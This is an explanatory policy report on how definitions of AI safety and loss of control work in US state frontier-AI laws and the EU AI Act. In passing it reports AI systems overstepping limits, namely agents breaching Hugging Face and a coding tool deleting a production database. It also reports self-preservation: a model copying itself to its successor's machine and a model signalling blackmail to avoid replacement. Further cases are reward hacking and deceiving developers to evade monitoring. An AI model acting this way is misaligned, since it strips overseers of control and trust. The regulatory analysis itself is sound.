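# How Legal and Institutional Definitions of AI Safety Shape What Gets Funded and Regulated

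## What "AI safety" can mean and how a definition takes effect

AI safety is the field of research and policy that deals with harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers gave it a technical agenda in the mid-2010s. Governments adopted the term too after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it or similar terms now appear in laws, presidential orders, the charters of public institutes and calls for research proposals. Drafters of these texts must decide, explicitly or implicitly, which harms count, and their choices have differed greatly. Safety can be the stated subject of both a bill about mass-casualty attacks and a list of principles about biased software.

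The definition of AI safety may shape what governments fund and regulate, or officials may first decide what to fund and regulate and then choose a definition that fits. Telling the two apart requires using terms carefully.

### Alignment, misuse and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts the usual example of how it fails. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded points because points were easier to reward than finishing places. The agent scored highest by driving in tight circles without ever finishing, collecting the same power-ups repeatedly, hitting other boats and occasionally catching fire.

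Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand personalised scam emails. The chatbot may be doing exactly what its user intends, so whether it is aligned depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, allows for the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

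Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. An incident in the summer of 2026 came close to this, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present. People stopped the incident, and the panel did not predict anything worse.

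Alignment and control are separate properties. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system which robustly pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, but other safeguards may still keep a misaligned system under control. The boat-racing agent, for example, was badly misaligned but easy to switch off. A grant call for alignment research and a law about loss of control therefore concern different things, even if the same researchers are interested in both.

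Official definitions of loss of control have not converged. The latest International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, defines it as scenarios in which general-purpose AI operates "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noted in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the older phrase left it unclear whether a scenario would count if recovery were possible but extremely costly, which it does under the new wording. The 2026 edition's glossary still uses the older phrase, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

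All of these are much narrower than the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its user plainly could not direct it reliably, so the event arguably fits the code's description, but it does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition because getting the system back under control was easy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a test closer to the EU's: humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system".

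Whether a loose or a tight definition of "loss of control" is better depends on its use. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date", and on a loose reading even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails is out of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the tight 2026 wording because emergency planners need a term confined to catastrophic and existential cases. But a regulator who wants early warnings would want the database case recorded too.

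*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that neither the tight nor the loose version defines control, and that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Bengio and colleagues recognise a related "passive" form, in which people hand over so many decisions that oversight weakens, but they exclude it from their main definition. A statute modelled on that definition would probably exclude it too.

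### Competing meanings of AI safety

The oldest technical sense of AI safety is the prevention of accidents. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) cite a 2016 paper with this focus by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who set out to reduce "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". This meaning mainly covers misalignment and loss of control, and it excludes deliberate misuse, such as fraud committed with a chatbot.

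Many official definitions of AI safety now also cover misuse. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report defines a safe system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It reserves "security" for a system's resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of its code.

The idea of product safety comes from engineering. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes a safe technology in this tradition as one whose risks stay within an acceptable limit under standard operating conditions. This definition suits a medical device or a hiring tool, but it fits loss of control poorly because the worry there is about a system that leaves those conditions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents.

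AI safety can also mean national security. Wang points to US export controls on advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China but become a safety measure once officials argue that fewer chips abroad mean fewer dangerous models. The American and British AI safety institutes, which have both since changed their names, moved partway toward this meaning. Loss of control can still count as a safety concern after such a move if officials see it as a threat to the state, but bias and privacy are less likely to.

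In its widest sense, AI safety covers every harm from AI. Official usage varies between this sense and narrower ones, sometimes under the same title. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Wang explains this tolerance for ambiguity by calling AI safety a "boundary object", a sociological term for an idea that lets different communities work together on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order put civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under this one heading. Such breadth helps build a coalition, but it makes it harder for an official to decide later whether a given project or incident falls within the text.

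### Should safety cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the widest meaning of "AI safety" is the right one. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Of the two rival definitions they consider, the Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

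They judge each by two purposes. The first is explanation, meaning that a good concept should show why the field's typical projects belong together. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and most of it applies whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. A definition that includes research on bomb-making instructions but excludes research on hate speech therefore splits a single problem.

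Their other, practical purpose for the concept is to help reduce harm, which it can do indirectly by influencing which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. They imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are expected to reduce, the second counts only reductions in future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. The second and third do worse because they pass over some projects that would have done more good. The two philosophers conclude that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to work that never mentions catastrophe.

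The proposal is narrower than it sounds. It excludes work on the legitimacy of power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish, because such work aims at something other than preventing harm.

One worry is that research on catastrophic risk would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. Such work would still come first if it reduces more harm than the alternatives, but they suspect that it does not and so should not come first.

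The definition admits nearly everything, so it no longer helps anyone rank what it covers, and somebody still has to judge that on merit. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a general primer on regulation, argues that the more precisely policymakers can identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the more effective their measures are likely to be. It also warns against overly broad regulatory categories.

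A merit ranking also might not be neutral. Uuk and colleagues argue that loss of control may systematically look less well evidenced than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is far easier to do and assess on existing systems. A grant panel that used the wide definition and scored proposals on the available evidence would tend to shift towards present harms, even if nobody had decided that they matter more. The argument for breadth seems strongest for a research field, where excluding people does real harm and nobody has to enforce the boundary, whereas a statute or a fixed budget has to list what it covers.

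### Safe under one text, unsafe under another

Wang compares two American documents that show how much such lists can differ. The first principle of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from 2022, is "Safe and Effective Systems". Safety there means preventing unintended harm, including discrimination and bias, through narrow use of data and independent audits. California's SB 1047 was mainly meant to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties or very large financial damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and a successor, SB 53, became law a year later.

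A model that sorts job applications and marks women down fails the Blueprint's principle, but SB 1047 would not have covered it, because unfair rejections, however many, are not a mass-casualty event. A general-purpose model with carefully limited data and a clean bias audit might satisfy much of the Blueprint, but if it could also guide an attacker through shutting down a power grid, it would be the kind of model that worried SB 1047's sponsors. Neither verdict is a mistake, because the two texts define "safe" by different tests.

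### Taking a definition apart

A legal definition of this kind has up to five parts. The coverage test determines which models or companies the definition applies to, often by the amount of computing used in training. The harm list names the kinds of harm or behaviour covered. A severity threshold sets the minimum amount of death, injury or damage. Exclusions remove particular cases, and qualifiers such as "foreseeable" or "demonstrable" set the required level of certainty.

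Consider an invented clause:

> The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must report any event that creates a foreseeable risk of death and in which the model evades its operator's control or helps a person build a weapon. This duty does not apply to military use.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent built on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations copies itself to rented servers during a trial before release and runs for nine days after staff order it to stop. It has access to a hospital's network the whole time, but nobody is hurt. The developer has to report this. Any one of the following changes would remove that duty, or at least let the developer's lawyers argue that it doesn't apply.

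| Piece | Original wording | Changed wording | Why the event drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | more than 10^25 operations | more than 10^26 operations | The model is too small |
| Harm list | evades control, or helps build a weapon | helps build a weapon | Only misuse is left |
| Severity threshold | creates a risk of death | causes ten or more deaths | Nobody died |
| Exclusions | military use | military use and testing before release | The agent escaped during a trial |
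| Qualifier | foreseeable risk | demonstrated risk | The developer can say that no study had shown the danger |

Only one of these changes alters the words about evading control. The other four versions still mention loss of control, so a reader who searched for it might conclude that the law dealt with it.

The exclusion for testing matters in practice because the agents in the Hugging Face breach were under evaluation at the time. Another reason to watch severity thresholds is that they can be hidden in the harm list. If the clause replaced "evades its operator's control" with the International AI Safety Report's definition, it would probably exclude the nine-day escape again, because control was regained without extreme cost. Stix and colleagues suggest treating severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) as two separate scales. They take their lower boundary from US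 homeland security planning, $1 billion in losses (about $1.4 billion after inflation), and call anything below it a "deviation". A statute with that threshold would cover some national emergencies but almost no warning signs of them.

The qualifier, such as "demonstrated" or "foreseeable", may be the least conspicuous part of a definition and, for loss of control, the most important. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, a label that describes its quality rather than the odds of losing control. No study scored high on how well its results would carry over to real deployment. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the Hugging Face breach has since added evidence from outside the laboratory. But Uuk and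 colleagues warn that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. A law that covers only "demonstrated" risks could therefore require proof that careful researchers cannot supply. A "foreseeable" standard is far easier to meet, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 that capable machines might come to dominate their makers.

### Three routes from words to effects

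Definitions take effect in three main ways, most directly by determining legal duties. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, so developers who follow the code must assess and mitigate it. If a harm falls outside a rule's definition, companies have no duty under that rule to address it and regulators cannot open a case, however alarming the harm.

A definition can also set the remit of a public institute, meaning the tasks and subjects the government assigns it. Remits are usually looser than statutes. In 2024 the American institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", which would cover almost any project its staff might propose. Wording like that doesn't require any particular work, so directors and ministers choose what the institute does.

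The last way a definition takes effect is by determining who is eligible for funding. A grant call that names its subject excludes work on other subjects, but applicants can adapt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that two papers might report similar experiments on present-day models while only one presents them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Under a call for work on catastrophic risk, the team behind that paper would get the grant, though the difference may lie in a few paragraphs of its introduction. So changing the wording of calls can change how researchers describe their work much faster than it changes the work.

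### When the wording misses the purpose

Legal drafters face much the same difficulty as the researchers who trained the boat. Their goal is hard to write down, so they write down something measurable that usually goes along with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for what results when a legal rule relies on such a proxy and the proxy fails. Its framework has three layers. The ideal specification is the true aim, such as winning the race or protecting the public. The design specification is what somebody wrote down, such as the boat's points system or the text of a statute. The revealed specification is what then happens, such as the boat going in circles or the rule as courts and agencies apply it.

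The article's simplest example is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imagined rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can still carry speakers in. Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. For example, a speed limit of 55 is cruder than "drive safely" but much easier to follow and enforce.

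Technology tends to widen the misfit. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviets then developed missiles that left their orbital path before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them broadly enough to include ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and legislators had to replace it. American export controls on supercomputers used a speed limit, which officials raised from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a faster system, yet controls of this type stayed in force until 2006.

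The coverage test is the part of an AI law most likely to become outdated. Biden's 2023 executive order applied its reporting rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer exceptional and misses capable ones that needed less computing. The term "frontier" has a similar weakness because it stands in for "able to cause severe harm", which might also be true of a less advanced model.

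The article's proposed remedies include regular review, quick amendment and a clause stating the rule's purpose, so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of that purpose. A determined agency can amend a rule quickly. After the chipmaker Nvidia redesigned its products to fit just under the 2022 export limits, the Commerce Department rewrote the rule in October 2023 and put it into force within a week. The article acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses. Such clauses also depend on a law's supporters sharing a purpose, and a coalition formed around a word with as many meanings as "safety" may not have one.

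## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier model safety that use almost the same definitions. California wrote the definitions in 2025 for SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. They are narrow, including loss of control and some forms of misuse but not bias, privacy or misinformation. Legislators rewrote them under pressure from industry, and the earlier drafts show what each change removed.

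### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 depends on two defined terms. "Catastrophic risk" determines what companies must plan for, and "critical safety incident" determines what they must report.

Both apply only to frontier models. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, defines these as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training one is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

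A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- provides expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
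- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore covers loss of control. A model that evades control can qualify without committing a crime, as long as it could cause enough deaths or property loss. The statute does not mention alignment, but a badly misaligned model could fit the wording on autonomous crime or evasion.

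The definition covers misuse less evenly. Help with a weapon counts regardless of who is in charge, but a cyberattack counts only if nobody is meaningfully supervising the model. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a $2 billion attack on a bank, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, but the same attack by an unsupervised agent would count. The definition also excludes harm that builds up gradually. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion in total, but none would come near the threshold.

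SB 53 also excludes some risks. It does not count risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It does not count risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which would probably exclude most military use. It also does not count harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property under the law, so share losses in a stock-market panic caused by a model would not count toward the $1 billion test.

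SB 53 requires only that a risk be foreseeable and material, a standard fairly favorable to people worried about loss of control. By contrast, when Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of an incident is much narrower. Gaining unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set during training, which in effect are the model), or altering or stealing them, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control of a frontier model must also cause death or bodily injury to count. One injured person is enough in either case. A third kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. This seems to require more than 50 casualties or more than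 $1 billion in losses, because the definition of catastrophic risk has its own threshold.

The remaining kind does not require injury or damage. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so a model that lies to a customer does not qualify. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

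Under the exception for evaluations, companies do not have to file a report when their own testers get a model to misbehave. But much of the evidence of AI deception comes from such tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislators received that September, describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor, and another in which Anthropic's Claude signalled that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The law would not require a report of either result. Outside such tests, the developer decides whether to file, so it is the first to judge whether the deception shows a material increase in risk.

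SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the disagreement between loose and tight meanings carries over into Californian law. The injury requirement will probably matter more. The invented agent that copied itself to rented servers hurt nobody. Even if its model were large enough for the law to apply, its developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes. A similar gap left the real Hugging Face breach outside the law, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called the omission a mistake.

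### What companies must do

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and mitigates such risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the decision to release a model. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

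In the committee's words, the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. It sets no standard for a framework's contents, and each company chooses its own thresholds for when a model could be dangerous. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

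A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The committee reasoned that the worst risks may appear well before release. An earlier draft would have made these internal-use assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

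Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would apparently not face it.

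The Act's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Late amendments also removed protection for contractors, including the outside testers developers hire to look for dangerous behaviour. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the result.

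California does not appear to have published any incident data yet. The emergency office's first annual report, which will give anonymised and aggregated figures, is not due until January 2027, and individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Since the office will count only critical safety incidents, the report could be nearly empty even if models escaped their developers' control several times in 2026. No official reviews of the companies' frameworks seem to be public either, and the duties the committee lists do not require an agency to conduct any. The state is still deciding how to implement much of the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

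### How the wording changed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model conducted or gave precise instructions for, or from serious crime by a model under limited human oversight. A catch-all covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition did not list a model evading control separately, but the catch-all could have covered a sufficiently disastrous case.

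SB 53 dropped the catch-all from the definition and added evasion, but the bigger change was in how the law used the definition. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down and to hire an outside auditor, and a first offence could have cost them 10% of the computing bill for training. Under SB 53, a company can release a model that it considers dangerous if its framework allows this and it publishes the summaries.

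Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models and for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Both criticisms also apply to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 placed a much lighter burden on companies, which suggests that SB 1047's definition of what it covered was not his main reason for the veto.

After the veto, Governor Newsom appointed a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency measure (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, contains the bill's definitions at that time, but amendments on September 5 changed nearly all of them.

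| Part of the definition | July 2025 | Final law | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | more than 100 | more than 50 | Nothing (the law became wider) |
| Source of the harm | a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | a single incident | Campaigns made up of many smaller events |
| Cyberattacks | the model conducts or assists in one | the model conducts one with no meaningful oversight | Attacks that people direct |
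| Other crimes | extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful oversight | Other felonies, and agents under light supervision |
| Access to or theft of weights | always an incident | an incident if someone dies or is hurt | Thefts with no known victim |
| Loss of control | causes death, injury or financial or property damage | causes death or injury | Damage to property alone, unless it exceeds $1 billion |
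| Deceiving the developer | any case outside a test for it | must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Cases that look minor |
| Models covered | all of a large developer's foundation models | only those above 10^26 operations | The same company's smaller models |

The July text also required a catastrophic risk to involve a "dangerous capability", meaning a model's capacity to do any of the things on the harm list. The September amendments deleted that term and moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk. This change alone removed little, because frameworks must still deal with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Changes to the items on the list had a much larger effect, especially the deletion of "assist in" from the entry on cyberattacks.

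The incident definition narrowed considerably after the July text. That text would have required the hypothetical agent's developer to report the escape, even if nobody was hurt, because the agent had taken its own weights without authorisation. The requirement would have applied even to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations if the company had trained another model above the compute threshold.

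The committee lists these changes among amendments made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits that were to start in 2030 and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. This is good evidence that a definition records a decision made on other grounds. Companies wanted fewer reports, and a narrower meaning of "incident" was one way to reduce them. The lower casualty threshold does not fit this pattern, but it matters less than it seems to, because a company that plans for an attack with 101 victims has probably planned for one with 51.

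The amendments also limited how the definitions can change later. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change which developers the law covers through regulation. Now the California Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers. No similar review applies to the list of harms or the four kinds of incident.

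### New York's rewrite

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, that version of the bill used the term "critical harm". It defined this as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by serious crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The bill barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

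Its definition of a "safety incident" was much wider than California's. It included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the escape or theft of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use. An incident counted even if it hurt no one, provided it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The nine-day escape would very likely have met that test.

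Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with wording almost identical to SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some additions. Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

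The replacement has weaker duties and a weaker incident definition than the original bill, but it defines the underlying risk more widely in some respects. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to more than 50, and evading control became a route to catastrophe in its own right. The original bill only required developers to test for evasion.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of "catastrophic risk" and all four kinds of "critical safety incident" word for word. Developers must report incidents sooner than in California, within 72 hours of obtaining facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The act has no whistleblower section.

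In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the additions that the sponsors stressed include a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can make rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That might let it ask for reports of near misses without a change to the statute, although a developer could argue that the legislature had already settled which incidents are reportable. California officials have no comparable power.

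### Illinois and its audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Ten days later, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The act repeats California's risk and incident definitions, again without substantive change. It combines New York's 72-hour deadline with California's whistleblower protection, which covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

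| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Reports of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | yes | no | yes |
| Independent audits | no | no | every year |
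| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois added an audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither the California nor the New York law requires an independent third party to check compliance. From 2028, every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

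The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a company to publish and follow a framework, release transparency reports, submit summaries of internal-use risk and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, so the audit does not directly cover it. An auditor could still find a missing report, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it. The Act does not directly require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe.

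This may be an oversight. Another part of the Act lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, if Congress passes one, and requires such a law to include audits of "critical safety incident reporting". Read literally, the Act requires a federal audit to cover more than the state's own. In New York, Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Senate, has since introduced a bill there that would have third parties verify whether developers follow their frameworks.

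The spread of the definitions suggests that they do more than record political bargains. California legislators narrowed the incident definition to satisfy opponents in Sacramento, and Illinois then enacted the same four categories in an otherwise stricter law. If Illinois legislators had started from the original RAISE Act, developers there might now have to report escapes in which nobody is hurt.

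### Harms left out

None of the three laws requires a developer to do anything about a model that discriminates, leaks personal data or spreads falsehoods, unless the model also creates a catastrophic risk. This is unusual. Most state AI laws and proposals focus on issues such as bias and discrimination, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

One objection is that the bill leaves out the better-documented harms. In its September analysis, the committee says that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations have already had real-world effects, and calls loss of control "less-established". It also discusses election deepfakes and persuasive chatbots at some length, but the bill addresses neither. Anyone who accepts Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of AI safety would find these omissions hard to justify.

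The committee's answer relies on "marginal risk", an idea it took from Newsom's working group. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. A search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might explain how to make a new one. The committee argues that everything on SB 53's harm list used to require expert knowledge.

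Marginal risk is a fairly persuasive reason for leaving out bias, because older software discriminated too. It is less persuasive for misinformation. A model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost, which no search engine could do, so the marginal risk looks substantial. The severity threshold and the short list of routes to harm are the real reasons misinformation is left out. It would be very hard to show that one false story had killed 50 people, and even then, spreading it is not one of the listed routes.

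The sponsors have mostly defended the need for safeguards and said little about what the laws omit. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, said at its signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, the Daily Herald reported. Wiener gave a more political account of SB 53, telling KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a bill that would be meaningful "and that he would sign".

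Few of the groups that lobbied on SB 53 seem to have fought over the omission. Oakland Privacy and the Public Interest Privacy Center both registered support. The business groups that wanted amendments complained about the revenue threshold, trade secrets and fines. Privacy and civil rights advocates can also use other laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* mentions that New York passed separate rules on chatbots and synthetic media in the same year. The New York and Illinois laws both state that their duties add to those under other laws, so existing discrimination law still applies to AI models.

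SB 53's research provisions use a much broader definition of good AI. They set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford the machines that large companies use. The cluster is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", which would easily include work on bias or privacy. Legislators thus used a narrow definition for what companies must do and a broad one for what the state might support. The broad definition imposes no duty on any developer, and the planning group can start only once the legislature appropriates money for it.

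## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and covers AI in nearly every industry. Most of it follows EU product safety law, under which a product must meet set requirements before anyone may sell it. During the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These rules introduced a second idea of safety, called "systemic risk". The Act therefore covers both biased hiring software and loss of control, but under different definitions and with different duties.

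### Safety as a matter of product law

Article 1 of the Act, as reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, provides for "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" and other public goods, including democracy and the environment. The Act never defines safety. *Article 3*, an annotated copy of the Act's definitions from the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists 70 terms, but not "safety" or "AI safety".

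The nearest term in the Act is "safety component", a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. An AI system that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, counts as "high-risk". So do most systems built for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and look for bias. The model that marks women down is clearly high-risk in Europe, though none of the three American state laws covers it.

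This part of the Act is poorly suited to loss of control because its rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider specifies in instructions and sales materials. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and a model that evades its developer is acting outside any purpose the provider specified.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not qualify. In a lift, AI that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but AI that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would not, unless its failure could hurt somebody. Legislators changed the definition to lighten the burden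 on companies, explaining that the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

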